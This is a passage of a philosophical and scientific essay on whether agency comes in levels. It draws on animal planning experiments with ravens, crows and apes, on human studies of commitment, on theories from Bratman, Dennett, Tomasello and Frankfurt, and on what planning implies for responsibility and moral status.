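In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) tested five ravens on two tasks to find out whether a bird could prepare for something other than a meal it had hidden. In one, the ravens had to drop a stone of the right size into an apparatus to get food. In the other, they had to exchange a token with a person for food. Wild ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter, so neither task depends on an obvious instinct.

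Four ravens took part in each task. After training, each bird chose from a tray that held the useful object and three useless ones. The apparatus or the person appeared later, in a different place.

| Situation | Stone | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | Chose and used it on about 11 of 14 trials | Chose it 143 times out of 144, and exchanged 78% of those chosen |
| 17-hour delay | Chose and used it on 89% of trials | Chose and exchanged it on 96% of trials |
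| 15-minute delay, with a smaller food reward available at once | Chose it on 74% of trials | Chose it on 73% of trials |
| No delay, with the smaller reward available at once | Chose and used it on every trial | Chose and exchanged it on every trial |

When the tray held the smaller reward but no useful object, the ravens always took the reward. When they chose a useful object instead, they therefore seem to have passed up the reward for something better, and they did so more often when they didn't have to wait. Kabadayi and Osvath argue that an object with a fixed value should have been equally attractive with or without a delay. However, by the time the ravens were tested without a delay, they had collected many more rewards with the same objects. They also walked past the apparatus or the person on their way to choose, which could have reminded them what the objects were for.

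First trials are important because the animal can't yet have learned from the test itself. The five ravens had eight first trials in total. They chose the useful object on all eight and later used it on six. They were very unlikely to be guessing, but their training had already taught them that these objects led to food.

### A learner that cannot imagine the future

Lind examined whether this training could explain the results. His computer model of an animal stores a value for each action in each situation, and a separate value for each object or situation. This second value can rise if the object or situation leads to something valuable. Dog trainers use the same principle when they pair the sound of a clicker with food. The dog comes to value the click, and will learn new behaviour to hear it.

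A simplified version of the model shows how a token can become more attractive than food. Suppose the token and the sight of the bartering person both start with a value of zero, and the food they lead to is worth 6. After each step in the sequence, the raven moves the value of what it has just experienced 20 percent of the way toward the value of what comes next:

new value = old value + 0.2 × (value of what comes next − old value)

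The first time the raven trades a token for food, the value of the person rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The token is still worth nothing, because the person was worth nothing when the raven took the token. On the second exchange, the token leads to a person worth 1.2, so its value rises to 0.24. By the sixth exchange, the token is worth about 2.07. In Lind's simulations, the smaller food reward is worth 2, so a raven that learned in this way would begin to prefer the token. The real ravens had 35 training trials with tokens, which would bring the token's value close to 6.

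Lind ran 500 simulated animals through the ape and raven procedures. They usually chose the useful object, but did worse when ravens could take food immediately and almost perfectly when there was no delay. The model also predicted that the ravens would do better than the apes, because the ravens had more training and could learn beforehand that the other objects were useless. Some predictions were less accurate. For example, the model underestimated how often the ravens chose the stone. Animals simulated with a simpler model, which did not assign values to objects, could not learn the tasks and increasingly chose the small reward.

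Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as making decisions about futures the animal can't currently perceive, in areas where it has no special predisposition. Lind points out that his associative learning model meets this definition, although it can't simulate different outcomes. He concludes only that we can't rule out associative learning as an explanation for the ape and raven results. The model's fit with those results doesn't show that the animals learned this way. The model also doesn't yet cover food-storing, so it doesn't explain the jay results.

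Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by changing what an object leads to without letting the animal use it again. For example, a trained raven might watch the bartering person refuse another bird's tokens. If the raven simulated the exchange, it should stop choosing tokens on the next trial. Under Lind's model, it would keep choosing them until it had made several exchanges without getting food. Lind also recommends testing animals without rewards, so that they can't keep learning during the test.

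Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, tested crows on apparatuses that required different tools. A crow saw a baited apparatus, chose from five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. The crows chose the tool that fitted the apparatus they had just seen, even when other tools had been useful before. A single value for each tool can't explain this, but the crows could have learned a separate value for each pairing of tool and apparatus, so the result doesn't prove that they imagined using the tool.

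### Preparing for two outcomes

People can also prepare for several futures when they don't know which will happen. In 2016, Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf tested this with a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. They dropped an item in at the top, and it could fall out of either opening at the bottom. The only way to be sure of catching it was to cover both.

They tested 90 children between two and four years old, and eight chimpanzees and orangutans. Most of the four-year-olds covered both openings on their first attempt, but none of the two-year-olds did. The apes usually covered only one. An agent that simulates only one outcome should do the same, and would catch the item about half the time.

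However, an ape could understand that there are two possibilities and still cover only one opening. It may be satisfied with catching the item half the time, or find it awkward to use both hands. In 2023, Jan Engelmann and colleagues tried a task closer to competition for food, in which chimpanzees could protect two pieces of food from a person trying to steal one. The chimpanzees protected both pieces more often when the person could take either than when it was clear which piece the person was after.

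The comparison shows that habit alone does not explain why the chimpanzees protected both pieces. They may have considered two possible futures, or they may have responded separately to how much danger each piece was in. Either way, the result weakens the case that the apes failed with the tube because of a general inability to prepare for alternatives.

### Plans with steps inside them

A creature could look far ahead without a hierarchical plan. To show hierarchy, it has to treat some goals as means to others. Animals do something like this when they use one tool to get another.

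In *Sequential Tool Use in Great Apes*, Martin-Ordas, Schumacher and Call (2012) gave chimpanzees, orangutans and bonobos two sticks that were too short to reach some food. Longer tools were also out of reach. The apes spontaneously used up to three tools in sequence to get the food. But they strongly preferred the longest tool, however far away the food was. An ape that worked backward from the food would need the longest tool only when the food was too far for the others. The apes may instead have followed the rule "get the longest tool", which would also solve the problem.

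New Caledonian crows can also use three tools in sequence. Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues gave seven captive crows six such tasks in *Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* (2009). They warn that a range of mental processes could produce this behaviour, so the number of steps isn't enough to show planning. A learner like Lind's could come to value a long stick because it leads to food, and then a short stick because it leads to the long one, and so complete the sequence without representing the whole plan.

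The evidence from people is better because researchers can use problems that defeat simpler strategies. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes a phone game in which people had to collect every gem on a grid without passing through the same point twice. In some problems, they could always move to the nearest gem. In others, that strategy led to a dead end, and they had to plan up to eight gems ahead. People tended to start with a plan only as deep as the problem required, which suggests that they adjusted how far ahead they looked to the difficulty of the problem.

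Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) measured planning depth in a game where players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. They fitted players' moves with a model that searches possible continuations and evaluates the resulting positions. The fitted model indicated that players looked further ahead as they gained expertise. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* bases its model of an expert, which searches about five moves deep, on this research, and argues that people who meet a new game rely on much shallower simulations. Measured planning depth therefore depends on experience as well as ability.

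Research on other tasks also suggests that people try to save effort. For example, *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* reports that players tend to think longer when more thought is more likely to improve their move. This supports Bratman's assumption that people have limited resources, but it fits equally well with a reinforcement learner that decides when to simulate.

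Carlos Correa and colleagues (2023) studied hierarchy more directly by examining which subgoals people choose. They showed 806 people networks of connected places and asked which places they would use to break up a journey. Their theory predicts that people choose subgoals that make planning easier without making the route much worse, and it fitted the answers better than two rival theories. In the simplest description of the results, people favoured places that lie on many of the shortest routes. Similarly, a traveller in a city would plan to reach the central station first, because most journeys pass through it.

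*Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* tested for evidence of plans before people began to move. It compared where people looked on a map with the shortest routes through one, two, three or four goals, and took the closest match as their planning depth. This method avoids treating a choice made along the way as part of the original plan. But eye movements are only indirect evidence of a plan, and on simple maps no planning depth fit clearly better than the others.

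These experiments provide good evidence that people divide problems into parts and look several steps ahead, but not that they commit to the result. A chess player who looks five moves ahead has to think again after each of the opponent's moves, and may abandon the whole line without reluctance. Someone can also choose the central station as a subgoal, then drop it as soon as a slightly better route appears.

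### Looking for commitment

Commitment is difficult to observe because a good plan and a firm intention usually lead to the same action. In the experiments with ravens, for example, a raven that had chosen a token had nothing better to exchange 15 minutes later, so it had no reason to reconsider. The token made one option better than before, just as leaving a basket in one of two valleys makes that valley a better choice.

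Efforts to protect a plan might be more informative. *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use* notes that the apes in earlier studies did not secure their tools against loss or hide them from competitors, and often lost them. The orangutan in the title put its tool somewhere safe until it needed the tool again. According to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, six of eight Goffin's cockatoos also kept hold of a tool between uses when it could get them five rewards. But these animals may simply have valued the tool, and the cockatoos needed it again almost immediately.

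A clearer test would be to make the original choice slightly worse and see whether the agent sticks to it. Shaozhe Cheng, Tao Gao and colleagues ran this test on people in 2023. Participants steered toward one of two equally desirable destinations on a screen. Sometimes an unexpected drift pushed them off course, making the other destination the better choice. People tended to keep going toward the original one, whereas a simulated agent driven only by desires would switch.

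People might have persisted just because rethinking took effort. But they also tended to choose paths that ruled out one destination over paths that kept both open. Saving effort after a setback can't explain this, because they did it before any setback. This is some of the best evidence that people form commitments beyond what their current desires favour. The games were short, though, so they don't show how people keep a plan for months.

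Animals can also become reluctant to change course. In 2018, Brian Sweis, David Redish and colleagues gave mice and rats a limited time to collect food from several places, each of which made them wait for it. People did a similar task with videos as rewards. All three species became less likely to give up the longer they had already waited, even when the remaining wait was the same. Time spent deciding whether to accept the wait did not have this effect. The animals' behaviour therefore changed once they had accepted an offer, as Bratman would expect of an intention. But they had only decided to stay where they were, so they had no further steps to work out.

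Showing that an animal has the kind of plan Bratman describes would take a more demanding experiment. In the evening, a chimpanzee could choose between two equally good feeding sites to visit the next morning, and then choose among several tools, each useful at only one of the sites. In the morning, the researchers could add a little more food at the site it had not chosen, and provide tools for both sites so that its choice of tool no longer mattered. If the chimpanzee had picked a tool to suit its earlier decision and still went to the original site, but switched when the other site became much better, it would show that it had filled in its plan over time and reasonably resisted reconsidering it. The researchers would also have to rule out a simple preference for the site it had thought about last.

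## Do the levels form a single ladder?

If reasoning and planning are both levels, one might be above the other, so that every agent with the higher capacity also has the lower one. Or they might be separate abilities, like swimming and reading, which a person can learn in either order.

Philosophers and psychologists who put capacities in order can mean different things by it. In an evolutionary order, one capacity appeared before another. In a logical order, nothing could have the later capacity without the earlier one. In an explanatory order, we understand the later capacity best by starting from the earlier one, as when Bratman designs imaginary creatures one capacity at a time. These orders can differ. Vertebrates had eyes long before they had legs, but legs don't depend on eyes, as blind cave salamanders show.

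### Dennett's tower

Dennett set out his ladder in two books of the 1990s, *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* and *Kinds of Minds*. He called it the Tower of Generate and Test because he thought all adaptive improvement comes from producing variants and keeping the ones that work. Darwinian creatures adapt only over generations, through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures try out actions in an inner model and discard the bad ones before acting. In Karl Popper's phrase, this lets our theories "die in our stead". Gregorian creatures use thinking tools that others have invented, especially language.

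Suppose some berries grow behind a thorn bush. A Skinnerian creature reaches through the thorns, gets scratched, and eventually learns to walk round. A Popperian creature imagines the scratch and walks round the first time. A Gregorian creature brings a stick because someone has told it to, even if it has never seen a thorn bush.

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, points out that Dennett uses the tower both to mark real stages in evolutionary history and to help explain how design and meaning can arise in a purely physical world. Godfrey-Smith mainly examines the history. He calls an order tower-like if one capacity must evolve before another, or always does. Every organism with the later capacity will then also have the earlier one, unless its lineage has lost it.

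To test this, Godfrey-Smith adds Humean creatures, which learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicted food. This learning does not work by generating and testing, and an animal could do it without noticing whether its own actions had good results. He draws on a 2013 survey of invertebrate learning by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng. In it, the animals known to learn from the results of their actions were a subset of those known to learn associations between events. In spiders and wasps, for example, researchers had found only learning of associations between events. Negative results are hard to publish, so some of the gaps may not be real, but the evidence so far suggests that the lower storeys form a tower. Godfrey-Smith sees no reason in principle why an animal could not learn from results without learning associations between events, so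 the order seems to be evolutionary rather than logical.

He thinks the higher levels form a network rather than a tower. Bees that have learned to choose the larger of two shapes can apply the rule to shapes of new sizes. Red-footed tortoises and stingrays can learn by imitation, although neither is very social. An animal therefore doesn't need to be able to run experiments in its head before it can learn from others. Dennett could reply that language gives Gregorian creatures far more than imitation could, but that would not show that they had to be Popperian first.

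Reasoning about causes may be another branch. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a tree and fruit fall. A Humean creature will expect fruit the next time it is windy. A Skinnerian creature will start shaking trees if it happens to shake one and gets fruit. An animal with a richer notion of cause could realise, without having tried it, that it can shake the tree itself. In 2014, Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a puzzle box with this structure. The crows repeated actions that had produced food but did not discover the new one, whereas two-year-old children did. Yet in another experiment, crows of this species chose the right tool in advance. The two tests differ in many ways, but they suggest that preparing for the future and inventing an intervention may not develop together.

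It is also unclear where planning begins in the tower. Dennett sometimes counts an animal as Popperian if it uses any information from its surroundings to filter which new actions it tries, and he concludes that fish qualify. Godfrey-Smith objects that a merely Humean creature could do this. He thinks a Popperian creature must assess the consequences of an action internally before performing it. People can do this, but he is unsure whether any other animal can. Depending on the definition, planning is either common among vertebrates or possibly unique to humans.

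### Tomasello's four kinds of agent

In *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* (2024), the psychologist Michael Tomasello orders agents by how they control their own decisions. Goal-directed agents work like a thermostat or a self-driving car, and decide only whether to perform an action. Intentional agents have an extra "executive" tier, on which they compare imagined actions before choosing one. Metacognitive agents have another tier that monitors the executive one, so they can review a decision when they learn something new. Finally, early humans formed shared agencies, in which partners, and later whole cultural groups, pursued common goals and held one another to common standards. In his 2022 book on the evolution of agency, Tomasello calls the last two kinds "rational" and "socially normative".

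Tomasello illustrates the difference between the first two kinds with an experiment on infants. Eight-month-olds readily lift a cloth to get a toy they have seen someone hide. But if they have found the toy under cloth A and then see it go under cloth B, they often search under A again. They do not reliably search under B until about eleven months. Tomasello thinks that with one cloth they only have to decide whether to lift it, while with two they have to compare options. However, younger infants might also fail because they have trouble remembering where the toy went last.

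| Kind of agent | What it adds | Where planning and reasoning come in |
|---|---|---|
| **Dennett:** Darwinian | Adaptation over generations | Neither |
| Skinnerian | Learning from the results of its own actions | Neither |
| Popperian | Trying out actions in an inner model | Planning as simulation |
| Gregorian | Thinking tools taken from others | Reasoning in language |
| **Tomasello:** goal-directed | Pursuing a goal flexibly | Neither |
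| Intentional | Comparing imagined actions | Planning as simulation |
| Rational | Reviewing its own decisions | Something close to reasoning |
| Socially normative | Shared goals and standards | Planning and reasoning with others |

Both ladders put planning below reasoning, but neither uses the terms quite as Bratman and Pettit do. A Popperian creature could run a fresh simulation before every action and never commit to anything. A rational agent in Tomasello's sense thinks about its own decisions, whereas Pettit's reasoner thinks about how propositions relate. Tomasello's account of childhood may come closest to Pettit's view. According to *Agency and Cognitive Development*, infants represent what is actual, toddlers also represent what is possible, and children of three or four begin to represent what is objectively or normatively necessary. This last step might include understanding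 that two statements cannot both be true.

Tomasello presents his ladder as an evolutionary order, with lizards, squirrels and chimpanzees representing the first land vertebrates, mammals and great apes. He describes a different order in children, who begin to pursue joint goals with a partner at 9 to 12 months, when they also become intentional agents, but cannot review their own decisions until they are three or four. If so, pursuing joint goals does not logically require metacognition, even if joint goals evolved later. He could still say that following the standards of a whole group requires metacognition, since he thinks children develop both at about the same age.

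Critics have also questioned the evolutionary order. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* points to sophisticated behaviour in fish and invertebrates, and sees no reason to start with reptiles. It also doubts that what looks like a spectrum can be strictly divided, although it proposes levels of its own. In *Tension in the Natural History of Human Thinking*, a commentary on an earlier book by Tomasello, Moll questions his use of modern chimpanzees as a model for the last ancestor they shared with us. She also argues that he wavers between saying that shared thinking adds to the abilities of other apes and saying that it transforms them. A ladder fits the additive view better, because if shared thinking transforms the older abilities, a person planning a trip is not just doing what a squirrel does plus something more.

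### Testing whether planning and reasoning are independent

If planning comes below reasoning, an agent should be able to plan without beliefs about propositions. Bratman's norms might seem to rule this out because they require Ana to keep her plans consistent, which she presumably does by asking whether two things can both be true.

But an agent can keep its plans consistent without asking that question. A calendar program can refuse to book two appointments for the same hour, and the compatibility filter that Bratman, Israel and Pollack designed works in much the same way. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* similarly argues that an organism choosing actions by their expected results needs to represent its goals and how one situation leads to another, but doesn't need to represent those representations.

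We can test the independence of the two capacities by looking for agents that have one without the other:

| | No beliefs about propositions | Beliefs about propositions |
|---|---|---|
| **No hierarchical plans** | The cylinder robot | A system that only checks arguments |
| **Hierarchical plans** | A classical planning program | An adult human |

The robot and the human are not evidence of whether the two capacities are independent, because capacities that always occurred together would fill the same two cells. The other two cells, where one capacity occurs without the other, matter more for that question.

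The classic example of a planning program is STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971. It represents a situation as a list of sentences. For each action, it stores what has to be true beforehand and what the action makes true or false. To right a bottle, for instance, a robot must be beside it and have a free gripper. If the robot is across the room, STRIPS makes getting to the bottle a subgoal. Earl Sacerdoti's ABSTRIPS (1974) planned hierarchically. It first made an outline that considered only the most important conditions, then filled in the rest.

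A program that only prints a plan is hardly an agent, but Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, carried out plans that STRIPS produced. *DiPRA* (2009) describes an agent closer to Bratman's theory, a simulated thief that looks for treasure in a 19-room house while avoiding guards. The thief has beliefs, goals and plans. It can change its plan and keep its goal, change its goal, or stay committed when circumstances change. Its plans control what it does in the simulation, but they leave the details of each movement to simpler routines that respond to what it meets on the way.

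It is less clear that STRIPS had no beliefs about propositions. It used a theorem prover to work out whether the conditions for an action followed from its list of sentences, so it detected relations between sentences. Pettit could dismiss this as automatic, like the program that deletes contradictions. If that reply is unconvincing, a better example would be a robot that plans with a map, dividing a journey into stages and each stage into turns. It would represent places and routes but no sentences.

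Such a robot would show that hierarchical planning does not logically require beliefs about propositions, but not that people could plan as they do without them. An engineer decides in advance which conflicts a program can detect, whereas Ana can notice that her café opens too late for her flight without being told to compare the two. The robot would also leave open whether any animal belongs in this cell. No experiment has yet shown an animal committing to a plan and then filling in the steps.

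Examples of reasoning without planning are harder to find. A proof checker such as Lean can determine whether each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones, but it is an agent only if we choose to describe it as one. It has no view about whether the premises are true, and no attitudes to change when a proof fails.

A better candidate is an imagined creature that compares its beliefs and gives up the less well supported of any two that conflict, but never makes plans. Nobody has built or found such a creature, so the example shows at most that the description contains no obvious contradiction. It may contain a hidden one, because to reason, an agent has to raise a question and stick with it until it has an answer. Comparing two short propositions takes a moment, but a mathematician may spend weeks on one lemma because she needs it for a later theorem, and this looks very much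 like carrying out a hierarchical plan. An agent without plans might therefore be able to reason only briefly.

Some people with brain damage come closer to a real case. In 1991, Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three people with frontal lobe injuries who did well on intelligence tests but had great difficulty with a list of simple shopping errands. They worked inefficiently, broke the rules and left tasks undone. So people can keep the abilities that intelligence tests measure after losing the ability to organise their actions. But these three could still form some plans, and they had learned to reason before their injuries, so their cases can't show whether a creature that had never been able to plan could learn to reason.

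Showing that neither capacity needs the other would take real agents in both cells. With a good example in one cell and a doubtful one in the other, planning may still come first. An empty cell wouldn't prove that planning comes first, because evolution and engineers may never have produced such an agent even if one is possible.

### Language models as a contested case

Language models, which are programs trained to continue text, are difficult to place in this table. In 2025, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed that an internal state of a model represents a belief only to the extent that it is accurate, coheres with the model's other such states, works the same way across different subjects, and affects what the model writes. By this standard, a state that only tracks which sentences are true is not yet a belief. Even meeting all four conditions would not show that a model has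 beliefs about propositions. Models can write that two claims conflict and then correct one of them, and they have the symbols that Pettit thinks reasoning needs. It is disputed whether they do this in order to get their beliefs right, or whether they have goals of their own.

There is clearer evidence that language models can plan a short way ahead. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. They found that, before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented possible last words, such as "rabbit". When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word. The model was therefore choosing an ending first and writing toward it, but planning one line of verse is little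 evidence of whether a model can keep a commitment when a better option appears. Whether it can may also depend on the software around it. Dung notes in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that ChatGPT acts only when someone sends it a prompt, and that a model that only outputs text cannot affect the world by itself. But many current systems let a model use tools and work through long tasks, storing its plans in files.

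### Higher-order desires as a rival mark

In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons differ from simpler agents in the structure of their desires. He describes two drug addicts who both want to take the drug and also want to refrain. The unwilling addict wants his desire to refrain to determine what he does, and when he takes the drug anyway, he feels that he has acted against his will. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on.

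Frankfurt thinks that being a person requires second-order volitions. Someone has a second-order volition when they want a particular desire to move them to act, as the unwilling addict does. Wanting only to have the desire is not enough. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who would like to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take it.

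This would be a different level from both Pettit's and Bratman's. Frankfurt allows that a wanton can reason well about how to get what he wants. The wanton addict could notice a contradiction in his dealer's story and spend a month arranging a reliable supply. A creature that can't plan or consider how two propositions are related might still want its fear not to move it right now. It would need to represent its own desires, which is a different ability from either of those.

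In 1975, Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is just another desire. If we can ask whether the addict really identifies with his craving, we can ask the same about his wish not to act on it, and a third-order desire would raise the same question. This is a serious objection to the idea that higher-order desires represent the person's own standpoint, and one reason to look to Bratman's policies instead. It is a weaker objection to the claim that higher-order desires mark a level, because however many desires the cylinder robot acquires about bottles and glasses, none of them will be a desire to care less about bottles.

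### Continuous growth

One alternative to a ladder is that agency grows by degrees. *Mind Everywhere* follows William James in defining intelligence as the ability to reach a goal by different means. On this definition, even a group of cells has a little intelligence, a person has much more, and agency has no particular starting point.

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, think this view blurs real distinctions. They grade systems by how far their models reach in time, using a theory on which organisms act to avoid being surprised. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the agent's model, so less probable observations are more surprising. Organisms can't usually calculate surprise directly, so according to the theory they reduce free energy, which is never lower than the surprise. Some systems reduce only their present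 free energy. Others also model the consequences of possible actions and choose those they expect to keep free energy low in future.

Agents differ by degree in how far ahead their models reach, which may be a second for one and a year for another. But Beni and Friston also draw a sharp line between systems that model the results of their possible actions and systems that don't. In their view, a system without such a model cannot have goals in the sense that people do, however well it keeps itself stable. They say that the weather, for example, has no goals.

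Measuring how far ahead a model reaches also leaves out much of what Pettit and Bratman describe. A program that calculates where the planets will be in a thousand years predicts much further ahead than Ana does, but it has made no commitments. Seeing further ahead would not help the waiter compare his two beliefs about table six either, because consistency between beliefs is not a relation between earlier and later events.

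### Separate dimensions

Another alternative is to give each agent a profile instead of a rank. In 2020, Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton proposed this for animal consciousness, using five dimensions: richness of perception, richness of positive and negative feelings, unity of experience at one time, connection of experience over time, and self-awareness. An octopus might perceive a great deal but have less unified experience, since its arms do much of their processing separately. On their view, it makes no sense to ask whether an octopus is more conscious than a crow overall.

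Dung cites this work as having a similar rationale to his own account of agency, which also has five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, planning, acting for reasons, and the ability to affect the world without help. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, would score very low on affecting the world but high on everything else. Planning and acting for reasons are separate dimensions. An agent that learns from rewards can take steps that are rewarded only later, which is enough for minimal planning. An agent can act for reasons, in Dung's sense, if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise them, though he leaves open whether there are other ways.

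If we score each of the five dimensions only as high or low, there are 2^5 = 32 possible profiles and 496 pairs of profiles. One profile clearly outranks another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. This is true of only 211 pairs, so 57 percent have no clear ranking. But if the five abilities always appeared in the same order, only six profiles would exist, and they would form a ladder. Whether agents form a ladder therefore depends on which profiles occur. Dung expects long-term planning to go with general intelligence, which would make some profiles rare.

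A single dimension can also contain breaks. Dung distinguishes habit from model-based choice, and an agent doesn't move from one to the other just by learning about more actions. So someone can accept Dung's profiles and still believe in levels.

### How levels could survive gradual evolution

Defenders of distinct levels can accept that there is no single ladder and that evolution is gradual. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett (2018) calls his four creatures deliberate caricatures and admits that he said too little about how one could evolve into the next. He wants to mark "plateaus" without denying that small steps led from one to another.

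Dennett's example of an intermediate case is a rat that becomes ill after eating something and avoids that food from then on. A purely Skinnerian creature would need several bad meals to learn this. The rat seems partway to Popperian because it rejects the food without having to try it again. But it lacks a model of what the food would do and relies on a fixed link between smell and sickness, so it is easy to trick.

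This is a good reply to the argument that a gradual history rules out levels, but it doesn't by itself show that there are any. If a slightly better memory were all a creature needed to start comparing two propositions, reasoning would not be a separate level. Pettit's defenders have to say that the creature would also need a way to represent consistency, which more memory would not provide. The problem is more serious for Bratman's level. An agent could resist reconsidering a decision for a second, an hour or a year, so commitment may grow by degrees from something like a reluctance to change direction. Hierarchy is a stronger case for a break, because an agent either can or can't treat one goal as a means to another.

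## What the levels imply for responsibility and moral status

An agent's ability to reason and plan may affect both its responsibility for its choices and its moral status. An agent is responsible for a choice if it can appropriately be praised or blamed for that choice. A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake. It is possible to have either without the other. A newborn baby has moral status, but nobody can sensibly blame it for crying. A court can fine a company, though few people think a company matters for its own sake.

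### Holding a group responsible

In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, and 193 people died. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the ferry company, but no court convicted the company or any of its employees. Pettit (2007) discusses the case in *Responsibility Incorporated* and argues that we should sometimes hold a group responsible as well as its members.

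Pettit sets three conditions for holding an agent responsible for a choice. Something good or bad must be at stake, the agent must be able to judge the value of its options, and it must have enough control to act on that judgment. If the cylinder robot knocks a heavy bottle onto a child, something bad is at stake, but the robot cannot judge that it is bad.

According to Pettit, groups can make such judgments because their members can put a proposition to the group and accept or reject it by an agreed procedure. The ferry company's directors could have considered whether it was wrong to let a ship sail before someone had checked the doors. This is the step that requires beliefs about propositions, because the directors would have had to compare the proposition with others the company had already accepted, such as that ships must leave on time, and decide which to give up. They could not safely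 decide by a simple vote on each proposition, since majority votes on connected questions can conflict.

A simpler agent could perhaps judge an act to be bad in the way that the robot judges a bottle to be upright, without any belief about a proposition, and it might then avoid such acts. But when we blame an agent, we usually expect it to be able to consider whether its reasons supported what it did. An agent that merely labelled some acts as bad could not do this.

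The control condition raises a different problem, because a company acts only through people, who control their own actions. Pettit compares this to a closed flask that cracks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule triggers the crack, but the boiling made it almost certain that some molecule would. Similarly, a company can make sure that someone checks the doors by assigning the job and arranging for a replacement if that person is ill. The company controls whether anyone checks and the sailor controls whether he does, so both can be at fault. If we blamed only individuals, each might have a good excuse, such as not knowing what the others had done, even though the company could easily have found out.

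Free will may require much less than responsibility does. List (2024) proposes in *Can AI systems have free will?* that an agent has free will if it acts on its beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and controls what it does, in the sense that its beliefs and desires make the difference to its actions. The cylinder robot might meet these conditions when it chooses between two fallen bottles. If so, it has free will but lacks the ability to judge its options, which responsibility requires.

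Responsibility may not require consciousness. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that an agent could act, have moral concepts and respond to moral reasons without being conscious. *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (Semler, 2025) argues that artificial agents of this kind would still differ from humans in moral status. We therefore can't infer that an agent has moral status just because we can hold it responsible.

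### Three claims about complexity and moral status

An agent's complexity could bear on its moral status in three ways. The ability to reason or plan might be evidence that the agent is conscious. It might raise how much is at stake for the agent, for example because a being with plans has more to lose. Or it might confer moral status by itself. Someone can accept any of these claims without accepting the others, and they have different consequences:

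| Case | Complexity is evidence of consciousness | Complexity raises the stakes | Complexity confers status by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person and a dog have equally bad headaches | Makes no difference if we already know that both feel pain | Makes no difference, unless the headache spoils the person's plans | The person's pain may count for more |
| A person and a dog die painlessly | Makes no difference if we already know that both are conscious | The person usually loses more | The person's loss may also count for more, unit for unit |
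| Someone destroys a robot that plans but, we know, feels nothing | The robot doesn't matter | Nothing is at stake, unless a being can have interests without feeling | The robot may matter for its own sake |

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, suggest that greater cognitive capacity may tend to bring about consciousness, though they say the link is unclear. One reason to suspect a link is that metacognition, roughly the ability to model one's own thinking, helps with decisions and has an important role in many theories of consciousness. But metacognition is different from both Pettit's level and Bratman's. The planning programs of the 1970s divided goals into subgoals, and hardly anyone thinks this is evidence that they were conscious. An inability to plan is also poor evidence that a being can't feel, since newborn babies can't plan but can feel pain.

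### What a planner loses by dying

Peter Singer thinks that pains of the same intensity and duration are equally bad, whoever feels them. But in *Practical Ethics* (1979) he argues that killing a person is usually worse than killing an animal that cannot think about its future, such as a snail, because death prevents the person's hopes and plans from being fulfilled.

If Ana dies in May, she will never make her June visit to her brother. The week's leave, the flight and the taxi she arranged only for that visit will also have been for nothing. Her death would therefore prevent what she was going to do and make some of what she has already done pointless.

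The argument doesn't depend on all of Bratman's theory. Someone who wants to see their grandchildren grow up also loses something by dying, even if they have made no plans to do so. A single frustrated plan may be a minor loss, since Ana might happily drop the Lisbon trip if her brother decided to visit. Death is worse because it ends all her plans and her ability to make new ones.

Death can also be bad because it takes away good experiences that a being would otherwise have had, whether or not the being looked forward to them. By this standard, a healthy calf might lose more than a dying man with a detailed plan for his last week. So planning can add to what a being loses by dying, but it doesn't determine the whole loss.

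The philosopher Gary Varner divides conscious beings into three groups in *Personhood, Ethics, and Animal Cognition* (2012). Persons understand their lives as stories and try to shape them. Near-persons are aware of their own past and future but have no such story. Merely sentient beings can feel but live entirely in the present. Varner holds that the lives of persons have the most moral significance, followed by those of near-persons and then those of the merely sentient. In a review of the book, Andrews (2014) lists chimpanzees, dolphins, elephants and scrub jays as Varner's near-persons, and rats, monkeys and parrots as possible ones.

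In *Far-Persons*, Comstock (2017) says that near-persons can plan for the next few hours but not past their next sleep. He considers Jenny, an orangutan Charles Darwin saw at the London Zoo. He says her life could go well or badly for her, but only a human could tell its story, because stories consist of propositions and she could not understand any. If he is right, planning one's whole life depends on language and on something close to the capacity that Pettit thinks reasoning requires.

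The time limit looks doubtful, because scrub jays have stored food in the evening for the next morning. Comstock could say that storing food isn't really planning, but this behavior is also part of the evidence for calling jays near-persons. He proposes a further group, far-persons, who choose among ways to get what they want but whose goals last only minutes. He thinks pigs belong to this group. With enough such groups, the stakes seem to rise gradually with how far ahead a being can look, rather than jump at a particular level.

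### Whether more developed agency counts for more

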